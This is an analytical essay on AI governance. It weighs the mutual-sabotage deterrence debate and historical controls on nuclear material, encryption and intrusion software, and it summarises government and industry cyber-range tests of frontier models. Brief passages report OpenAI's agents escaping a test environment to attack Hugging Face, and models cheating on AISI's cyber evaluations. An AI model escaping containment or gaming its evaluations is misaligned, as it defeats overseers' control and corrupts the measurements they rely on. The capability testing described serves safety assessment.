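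Hendrycks and Khoja have a better answer to the objection that deterrence lacks clear red lines. Critics at RAND see no obvious threshold at which to attack, and David Abecassis suggests that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that deterrence has never needed a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

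That answers the objection that a vague threat can't deter. But everyone would notice if the grid went down, whereas the share of a laboratory's research done by AI can rise gradually for years. Delaney describes how a country could exploit this by adding a little computing power at a time, so that no single step looks worth a war. A vague line can work when people can see that someone has crossed it, so this problem is again one of visibility.

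### Whether the threat is credible

The RAND paper also argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to build underground easily, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. A saboteur who can spoil one training run or stop one shipment of parts doesn't need to hit hundreds of buildings. Their reply makes a reasonable case that sabotage could delay a project, at least until the owner disperses and protects it.

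The argument is weaker on whether a government would dare to use force. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Delaney ranks the possible attacks from least to most severe: cyberattacks, hired saboteurs, the killing of researchers, missile strikes and nuclear detonations. He thinks each is much less likely than the one before it. Cyberattacks are the most believable threat because they are already normal between rivals, but they are also the attacks a well-funded project could most easily survive.

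Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't require the victim to know who attacked, because the risk of sabotage is itself a deterrent. They also want early, limited attacks to signal that a line has been crossed. An anonymous attack is a poor signal, since the victim may blame a different country or think its equipment failed.

Even a credible threat might not be enough. The RAND authors point out that a state that halts its programme loses it, which is much the same loss as having a rival destroy it. Suppose that a state can stop, which counts as zero, or race. If it races, it reaches superintelligence with probability p and gains V. Otherwise the rival disables the project, and the state suffers an extra cost C on top of losing the programme. Racing is worthwhile on average when

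p × V > (1 − p) × C

If a state that races loses only its programme to sabotage, C is zero and racing is worthwhile at any chance of success. With a one-in-ten chance, C must exceed a ninth of V to deter racing. When the prize is world dominance, a ninth of V is enormous, and probably only the threat of a wider war could match it.

In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM is useful even if a determined rival races anyway, because the rival has to spend money protecting its project and may choose less dangerous methods than a recursion. They still expect a state that anticipated the full response to hold back. This partly answers the RAND objection, since the cost of protection does count towards deterrence, but slowing and steering a race is a more modest goal than preventing it.

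### Stability and the speed of change

Under mutual assured destruction in the Cold War, each side could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so neither had a reason to strike first. Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses this source of stability by basing peace on a standing threat of first strikes. He and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studies the other with near-paranoid intensity and could easily misread what it sees.

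Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works by pre-emption and say that critics shouldn't hold it to the standards of a doctrine about retaliation. They also reject the RAND critique's description of threatened sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". They argue that seeking total dominance is the coercive act and that stopping it is self-defence. This is convincing if the target is a bid for dominance. However, much of the same computing power will serve paying customers, and a government whose companies lose a data centre to a missile is unlikely to accept its rival's claim that the data centre was being used to seek dominance.

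Mazarr bases his alternative on a different forecast. He expects superintelligence to come in many small steps, with some fields moving much faster than others. Many benefits would take years to appear, because scientists have to check discoveries and factories have to make the products. There would then be no single moment when one country could seize control of the rest. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other closely, keep up in AI development and, above all, invest in resilience.

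Hendrycks and Khoja regard heavy protection of data centres as a provocation, whereas Mazarr would hide, disperse and defend them so that a first strike could not succeed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making the AI industry harder to disable. According to a July 2026 RAND report, a country that is not the first to develop advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it copes better with the accidents and disruption that follow.

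This dispute depends more on how likely a sudden, decisive lead is than on any detail of deterrence theory. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford says that MAIM rests on the premise that superintelligence leads to world domination. He and Delaney question this premise partly because China and the United States are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursive AI development could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Their prediction may be right, but nobody has yet observed such a process from start to finish.

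Nuclear weapons also make dominance harder to achieve. A state can keep its nuclear command systems off any outside network, and Delaney expects that even an early superintelligence would fail to disable every warhead, perhaps leaving dozens for retaliation. Rehman thinks AI might be able to find missile submarines from tiny disturbances in the water, but it could also create decoys and false signals, so the contest between hiding and finding submarines would speed up without a clear winner.

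Delaney quantifies the argument by splitting MAIM into three claims, each conditional on the ones before it. He assumes that the United States is the leader and China is the saboteur.

| Claim | A main reason for | A main reason against | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds a superintelligence | A small lead could grow quickly once AI does the research | Nuclear deterrence would be hard to overcome | About 70% |
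| China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months | Governments take large risks to keep their sovereignty | China will fear escalation | About 60% |
| The United States will back down rather than risk a world war | Americans want to avoid nuclear war more than they want dominance | Leaders may think that China is bluffing | About 60% |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25%. The result would rise to 39% if each estimate were ten percentage points higher, and fall to 15% if each were ten points lower. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, made after he had read Hendrycks and Khoja's reply. They suggest that governments should neither ignore MAIM nor make it their only plan.

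### National strength through wide adoption

Someone who thinks a decisive lead is unlikely can still regard AI as strategic. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies how general-purpose technologies, which most of an economy uses, have changed the balance between great powers. He argues that the advantage usually goes to the country that spreads the technology most widely through its economy, rather than, as is commonly thought, the country that invents it first and dominates the new industry. In his view, spreading a technology requires many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers partly because so many of its factories adopted machine tools.

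Rehman, drawing on Ding, warns that comparing AI to nuclear weapons may exaggerate how fast advanced AI would change the world. The bomb's effect was immediate and visible to everyone, whereas general-purpose technologies take years or decades to spread, a point Narayanan and Kapoor also stress. Mazarr says most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a similar outlook, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

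If Ding is right, AI can be strategic and weapons-type restrictions can still weaken the state that imposes them. Locking up warheads does little to reduce a country's economic output, because factories don't use them. But hospitals, software firms and army units lose a tool when their country locks up its best AI models, and its engineers lose the practice that makes a technology useful. The June order had this effect on a small scale, since American customers lost Fable 5 as well.

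The burden of a restriction depends on what it restricts. Export controls on chips reduce chip makers' sales but don't directly stop American companies from using AI. A filter that blocks requests for help with a pathogen barely affects most firms, while requiring a licence for every new use would be a heavy burden. Ding's argument concerns national power over decades, so it has little bearing on terrorism. And if a recursion did produce a superintelligence within months, slow adoption elsewhere in the economy might not protect the rivals of the country that had it.

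### Capabilities that developers did not foresee

Derek Thompson's case for treating AI as abnormal relies on surprise. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) accepts that AI's economic record so far looks normal. He also grants that new technologies normally bring contests between attack and defence, as with locks and lockpicks, and that these have tended to settle down. His doubt begins with recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better one. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that AI will reach this stage by 2028.

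In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan focus on a related argument of Thompson's that doesn't depend on AI improving itself. Training can give a model abilities that its developers neither planned nor knew about, so a company may discover a dangerous one only after release. Thompson therefore thinks the government may need to keep some products off the market.

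Kapoor and Narayanan answer by applying their test of whether attackers or defenders gain more. Their main evidence is software that searches for flaws in other software. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and records which ones make it crash. For years, such tools have been better than any human at finding certain flaws, and anyone can download them. The tools became mainly defensive because defenders paid for much of their development and have deeper access to the systems being tested.

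The example shows that a superhuman ability to find flaws need not be a disaster, but it is less reassuring about agents. A fuzzer only reports a crash, and a skilled person must then work out whether and how to use it to break in. An agent may be able to do that work too, which would let people without the skill carry out attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect a smooth transition either. They recall a time when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines, and they think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk now.

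Unforeseen abilities also make it harder to prepare. Some defences, such as backups, quick patching and plans for working without computers, help against almost any threat, but others require defenders to know what is coming. Thompson's point is therefore a good reason to test models before release and to let defenders use them first. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a mild version of this, voluntary testing before release, which they rate as a fairly light intervention that could give defenders time to prepare.

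They disagree with Thompson about lasting restrictions because they fear that governments would have to keep tightening them as models improved, moving from licences for new releases to limits on open weights and perhaps on researchers' travel. One discovery that made training much cheaper could still make the restrictions ineffective, and the damage would be worse if the country had neglected its other defences. Supporters of early control have to show that it would cause a long enough delay to matter, and the case for resilience requires evidence that hospitals and water companies will use that time to strengthen their defences.

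### Custody of warheads and models

In a September 2026 article in War on the Rocks, Rebecca Gibbons compares physical control over nuclear weapons with control over AI. The American military uses the term "surety" to mean that its nuclear weapons are "safe, secure, and under positive control". Soldiers guard the warheads, and technical systems prevent unauthorised use. AI companies, by contrast, make money by getting their models to as many users as possible. They have taken some precautions, such as first giving Claude Mythos 5 only to trusted users who could fix security flaws, but Gibbons considers these steps modest.

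She also contrasts the people in charge of nuclear weapons with those in charge of AI. Voters choose an American president, Congress can impeach one, and officers can refuse an unlawful order to launch. The head of an AI company answers mainly to investors. This difference supports outside oversight of release decisions even if a model is much less dangerous than a bomb, because the public has no say in a decision that could harm it.

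Gibbons argues that if advanced models pose the existential threat that some experts describe, companies should guard them as carefully as warheads, and she asks whether that is possible. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. She sees this as a sign that AI will be harder to contain than warheads, which don't try to escape.

Developers who offer hosted access to a model keep custody of its weights, which they would give up by releasing them openly. Gibbons is right that even hosted access provides nothing like the control kept over a warhead, since users still get the capability. But it lets a country adopt AI widely, as Ding's argument recommends, without distributing copies of the model. This works only while nobody steals the weights and the provider's safeguards withstand determined users.

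## Historical evidence from nuclear material, encryption and hacking tools

People who argue about AI often cite three earlier attempts by governments to restrict access to a dangerous capability. International inspectors count nuclear material, and the nuclear controls have partly worked for more than half a century. The United States restricted exports of encryption in the 1990s but gave up most of those controls within ten years of the first serious challenge to them. In 2013, about forty states agreed to license sales of certain hacking tools, but they had to rewrite the rule because it also restricted people who defend computers.

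### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb already knew that no essential secret would keep others from building one, as the nuclear policy scholar Ankit Panda writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The hard part is obtaining the fuel, and Panda counts only two materials as suitable for a bomb's core. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and a state needs large plants to concentrate it. Plutonium-239 hardly occurs in nature and has to come from a reactor. Governments could therefore focus on controlling these materials and worry less about the knowledge.

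The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, runs the inspections known as nuclear safeguards. Its basic unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). The figures allow for losses in manufacturing, so the plutonium figure is higher than the roughly 6 kg in the Nagasaki bomb. Critics have long argued that a skilled designer could make a bomb with less.

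Inspectors audit a nuclear site much as an accountant audits a warehouse:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The operator keeps the records. Inspectors check them by weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to laboratories, and they use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

The audit has limited precision. Suppose a plant extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel and measures it with an error of 1%. That is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so a single annual audit could easily miss the theft of enough plutonium for several bombs. Inspectors therefore audit such plants more often and rely heavily on cameras and continuous measurement. For separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within about a month.

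A nuclear audit covers only the material that a state declares. Iraq ran a large secret enrichment programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The International Atomic Energy Agency then began swabbing surfaces for microscopic particles that reveal undeclared work, and in 1997 it adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors access to more places.

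Counting plutonium works because nobody can copy it. If a thief takes 8 kg, the stock is 8 kg smaller. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so the same kind of audit would find nothing missing. Chips can be counted like uranium, but Panda doubts that anyone can set a significant quantity for compute, because data, training methods and design also determine how dangerous a model is. Any such limit would also go out of date, whereas the IAEA's figures have barely changed since the 1970s. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds every year, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 10^24 within four years to cover the same ability.

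### What the nuclear regime achieved

The inspections support a political bargain. The United States and the Soviet Union expected a wave of new nuclear states and, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, became tacit partners in preventing it. Serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965 and led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. Sharing civilian technology carried its own risks. For its 1974 nuclear test, India used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

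President Kennedy predicted in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb within a decade, whereas nine have it today. A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs* argues that the treaty and the inspectors get too much credit for this. The news site Minval published the essay in Russian, and Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza* summarised it in Romanian. The essay sorts the states that gave up the bomb by their reasons:

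- South Korea and Taiwan stopped under heavy American pressure, which combined security guarantees and market access with a threat to withdraw military support.
- Sweden and Switzerland found their programmes too expensive.
- Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies.
- South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them as apartheid ended.
- Libya gave way to long American and British pressure, and Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes.

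India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to build the bomb, and they succeeded.

The essay is probably right that inspections alone would not have stopped many of these states, but it overstates how well air strikes work. Iraq greatly expanded its secret nuclear work after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. The essay also gives little weight to what inspectors contribute when others apply the pressure. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea did, and in 1992 IAEA inspectors found from samples that its account of its plutonium was false, but other governments could not make North Korea stop.

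Inspection has been the cheaper part of nuclear control. The IAEA has spent very roughly €150 million a year on safeguards in recent years, while the security guarantees, sanctions and military action that made other states comply cost vastly more. An AI regime that copied only the inspections would therefore leave out the harder part.

In February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and national security. They doubted that anyone could create a full AI counterpart to the nuclear regime, and thought small agreements, voluntary commitments and regular talks between experts were more plausible starting points. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the event, campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI and might have hoped for a less sceptical conclusion.

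The *Foreign Affairs* essay adds that AI has had no Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. Röhrlich considers the usual story about Hiroshima too simple. More than a decade passed between the bombing and the founding of the IAEA, and several people involved in the early debates thought they could not prevent the bomb from spreading. States eventually adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable. A disaster may help get rules passed, but the nuclear case gives little reason to expect good rules to follow quickly.

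### Why export controls on encryption failed

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the Cold War, armies and spies were its main users, and the United States kept it on the Munitions List alongside tanks and missiles. Americans could use any encryption within the country, but they needed a licence from the State Department to export it.

In the early 1990s, US officials generally let companies export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were at most 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. A computer that tries a million keys a second can test them all in 13 days. The same computer would need about 10^25 years for a 128-bit key, which Americans could already use within the United States. In 1995, a French researcher used idle computers to break a message from the export version of Netscape's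 browser in about eight days.

The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program with strong encryption, in 1991. Copies soon reached other countries through the internet. Federal authorities investigated him for about three years under the Arms Export Control Act and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. The export rules did not cover printed books, and anyone abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with the code for another encryption method, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

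In November 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. This changed its classification and the agency in charge, but exporting strong encryption still required a licence. Companies could export products with somewhat longer keys if they worked on systems that would let the police recover the keys. The Commerce Department did not substantially relax the controls until January 2000, when it allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review, and let people post source code online if they notified the government.

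American export controls on encryption failed because strong encryption needed no scarce material and its mathematics was already public, in the United States and abroad. One capable programmer could write a good program, and everyone else could copy it. Businesses also needed encryption for online payments, so the controls had powerful domestic opponents. The controls did keep many people on weak software for years, which probably helped American intelligence. But the weak software outlasted the controls, and in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

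The comparison with encryption suits published weights much better than unpublished ones. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on open-weight models work only at the right chokepoints. Encryption had no chokepoint, but a frontier model has one before release, because nobody can train it at home the way Zimmermann wrote PGP.

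### What the encryption cases settled

Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the end of the encryption controls to both court rulings and executive action, but the courts decided less than people often suppose.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge held that source code is speech and that the government's licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed by two votes to one, because officials had too much discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend a refusal in court. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules first and the rehearing never took place, so the best-known ruling that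 code is speech binds no court.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment's protection of speech covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also said the government may regulate what code does if it shows that the harm is real and that the rule doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules on encryption met this standard, and the Supreme Court never ruled on the question.

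The Junger decision came three months after the government relaxed export controls on encryption, so it can't have caused the change. The Bernstein ruling may have contributed, but by then the government was also under heavy commercial pressure.

### The rule on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among about forty states, including the United States and most of Europe, on which weapons and dual-use goods to license for export. In December 2013, its members added a control aimed at companies that sold surveillance software to repressive governments. The rule defined "intrusion software" as software that evades detection or defeats a device's protections in order to take or change data, or to make a program run instructions supplied from outside. Members agreed to require export licences for systems that create, deliver or operate such software, and for the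 technical knowledge needed to develop it. They left the intrusion software itself off the list so that a victim with an infected laptop would not need a licence to cross a border.

In May 2015, the United States published a draft rule that would have required licences to export hacking tools to every country except Canada. Security researchers objected that the rule's definition of these tools covered their ordinary work. Researchers often show that a flaw is serious by writing code that exploits it and sending that code to the software's maker, who may be abroad. Under the draft, this could have required a licence, and so could a conversation between an American engineer and a foreign colleague in the same office. Attackers were unlikely to apply for licences, so the rule would have delayed the people repairing the flaws. The Commerce Department shelved the draft after receiving hundreds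 of comments, most of them critical.

In 2017, the Wassenaar members exempted technical exchanges for reporting flaws and responding to attacks, and narrowed the part of the rule about operating intrusion software. The United States adopted a version of the rule in 2021, with a licence exception for many cybersecurity exports. The members had first defined the danger by what the software does, then corrected the rule to consider why people were exchanging it.

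It is hard to tell how well the rule worked, because nobody can count the sales it prevented. A licensing requirement stops such exports only if the government that issues the licences wants to stop them. The Italian company Hacking Team had a broad export licence from its government until 2016, even though documents leaked in 2015 showed that it dealt with repressive governments. Israel, which is outside the arrangement but uses its control lists, licensed foreign sales of the spyware Pegasus.

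The Wassenaar Arrangement also has a general exception for publicly available software. A company that gave away a basic hacking tool and sold a better version might therefore need a licence only for the paid one. The exception protects open research, but it also exempts the software that spreads most easily. The 2025 American control on model weights had a similar gap because it exempted open weights.

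### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

If weights are speech, an American law requiring permission to publish them would face a challenge like Bernstein's. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also explore whether weights count as protected expression.

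The Junger decision doesn't settle whether model weights are protected speech, because it relied on programmers using source code to communicate. People can read source code and learn how a program works, but they can learn almost nothing from a list of two trillion numbers until a computer runs it. A Lawfare article argued that there is no general right to distribute weights. Muffett, in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, called this "poppycock" and predicted that people would be printing weights on T-shirts by 2026. At 10,000 numbers a shirt, a model of this size would need 200 million shirts. Size alone doesn't disqualify weights as speech, but it makes them very different from the few lines of code on the encryption T-shirts.

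Still, researchers study weights to find out how models work, and they publish them so that others can check and extend the research. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), written for a Commerce Department inquiry into open models, argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict their publication and use. Corbin Barthold's *AI + 1A* (2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, instead defends what models produce. It argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that companies exercise editorial judgement when they choose training data and set a model's limits. This would help someone challenge restrictions on what a chatbot may discuss, but it is less useful against a rule that restricts a file because it can be used to break into computers.

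A court that followed the Junger decision would probably ask whether the rule targets a model's function or its message, and what evidence of harm the government has. A licensing law would be more likely to survive a challenge if it had clear criteria, a short deadline, quick court review and a requirement that the government justify a refusal. The judges in Bernstein objected that the encryption export rules lacked most of these protections. Including them would place little burden on the government and would partly answer Patel's objection to vague safety powers.

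American courts and lawmakers have also tried to restrict speech about weapons. In 1979, a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no appeals court ruled on the ban. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a bill whose first draft, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. A similar rule for model weights would punish only developers who knowingly helped an attacker, so it wouldn't stop one from publishing a dangerous model in good faith.

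### The limits of three cases

Each side of the AI debate tends to choose the history that supports it. People who want an international AI agency cite the IAEA, while Kapoor and Narayanan focus on encryption. But they also mention dynamite, after which Americans accepted much more government surveillance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history alone. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that attempts to control other information technologies would be a better guide. A fair sample would also include chemical weapons, missiles and genetic engineering, where the record of control is different again.

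Even if these three cases were representative, they differ in too many ways at once to show which feature mattered most.

| Technology | Scarce input | Cost of a second copy | Main makers | Use in defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium | High | States | Deterrence |
| Encryption | None | Almost nothing | Companies and individuals | Protects almost all online traffic |
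| Hacking tools | Expert skill and knowledge of unrepaired flaws | Almost nothing | Companies, individuals and states | Finding and repairing flaws |
| Frontier model weights | Compute for training | Almost nothing | A few companies | Finding and repairing flaws, among many other uses |

Nuclear control may have lasted because the fuel is scarce, because copies are expensive, or because states own the weapons. Frontier models need a scarce input, as nuclear weapons do, and are easy to copy, as encryption is. None of the three historical cases combines both features. The history gives good reasons to expect controls on published weights to fail, but it is much less informative about controls on training or hosted access.

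None of the three regimes dealt with software that chooses its own actions. Computer worms spread without an operator, but they follow their authors' instructions. Export licences regulate transfers from one party to another. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, nobody had exported or sold them, so there was no transfer to block.

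## Controlled tests of how much harm a model can do

If the consequences of AI are bounded, a capable model should run into limits when it attacks a defended network, coaches a beginner in a laboratory or tries to persuade someone to hand over money. Researchers can test each of these directly. They can also test a model with its safeguards switched off, which shows roughly what someone who stole the weights could do with it. These tests measure ability in one setting, and real-world damage would also depend on who used the model and how well their targets could defend themselves.

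### Simulated company networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests frontier models, often before their release. Some of its tests use a cyber range, a simulated network that a model tries to take over. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company and requires an attacker to complete 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

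AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the improvement could easily be luck, although the later version also solved a second range that the earlier one had failed to solve.

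Neither range had active defenders. The attacker started inside the network, met no defensive software and faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access. In July, AISI still listed the same gaps. The Decoder reported that by then OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete all 32 steps, so AISI needed a harder test.

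On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of a test on a new range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has much stronger protections than the earlier range, The Last Ones, and nobody planted a way in. The models had to take control of the research division's Windows computers without login details or hints. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a sharp difference in performance between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors.

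| Range | Model | Attempts that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Second, industrial range | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
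| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At the median price, a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 attempts. A skilled human team can work on only a few networks at a time, so cheap runs could raise the total harm even if no single attack did more damage than before.

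Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several important limits of the test. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The simulated computers ran automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. One Windows security feature was off because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

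AISI also made a mistake in setting up the network, which let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise". The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the models could get past a company's outer defences. Unintended routes are a common problem in this kind of testing, and in July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats can score well without the skill the testers wanted to measure, although a real attacker wouldn't care which route worked.

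AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). More computing power, better tools or a human guide might well improve the results. The test therefore shows the models' minimum skill, but not the minimum they could do to a company with a good security team, which would have many hours to notice a typical run.

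Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, makes a similar distinction. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he warns against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided, given the weak security the NCSC commonly finds. For those companies, the lack of a security team in Zero Energy may be realistic.

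### Active defenders and real software

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, published in April 2026, describes an experiment that includes the defenders AISI left out, pitting AI attackers against AI defenders on several simulated networks. The attackers succeeded 41 to 100% of the time without defenders and 0 to 55% of the time with them.

Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the experiment, kept the attacker out of all 15 machines when it defended a network in one military scenario. In a company scenario, it tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%. The defenders depended heavily on good monitoring and made some of the same security mistakes as human teams. These results support the claim that defences can limit harm, but they don't show how well Opus 4.6 would defend against a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra. An organisation would also have to install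 such a defender and give it access to the right records.

Tests on a simulated network also can't show whether a model can break the software people actually use. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, worked with OpenAI to try GPT-6 Astra on current commercial software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a browser component and an up-to-date phone, and showed that an attacker could exploit them. Irregular had turned off one of the browser's main protections, so the browser flaw alone would not have given an attacker full control.

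Irregular sorted the challenges by how hard it expected them to be:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult the challenges are for a model. Its failure on the elite challenges is more informative because it fits Irregular's finding that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In a separate set of tasks, Astra scored about the same as its predecessor (52% against 51%) on evasion, broadly the skill of avoiding detection. If that holds elsewhere, close network monitoring may remain useful even as models get much better at finding ways in.

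### Comparison with older bug-finding tools

These results provide a test of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument from fuzzers. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they also mention symbolic execution engines, which work out what inputs would make a program run each part of its code. They accept that language models are a real improvement but see them as an addition to decades of such tools.

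In Zero Energy, the Astra models did most of the attack work that those tools had left to a skilled person. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

The nearest precedent is probably a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which machines found, exploited and repaired software flaws without human help. However, they worked on a simplified operating system made for the contest. A shortage of people who could do the rest of an attacker's work limited the harm that the older tools caused. The Zero Energy results suggest that this shortage may matter much less in future.

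Kapoor and Narayanan's broader point, that defenders can use the same tools, is easier to support. In a two-week exercise, AISI used frontier models to look for mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform. The models helped AISI find several real problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. But equal access to a model doesn't benefit both sides equally. AISI had engineers who could check and fix what the models found, and a small hospital may have nobody to do that. An attacker can also use a flaw as soon as it works, while a defender may have to test a repair and schedule time to take machines offline.

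### Novices in a biology laboratory

Written tests of biological knowledge give alarming results, but someone with correct instructions can still fail in the laboratory, because much laboratory skill comes from practice. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI found that some models beat researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge and made more advanced laboratory expertise accessible to laypeople.

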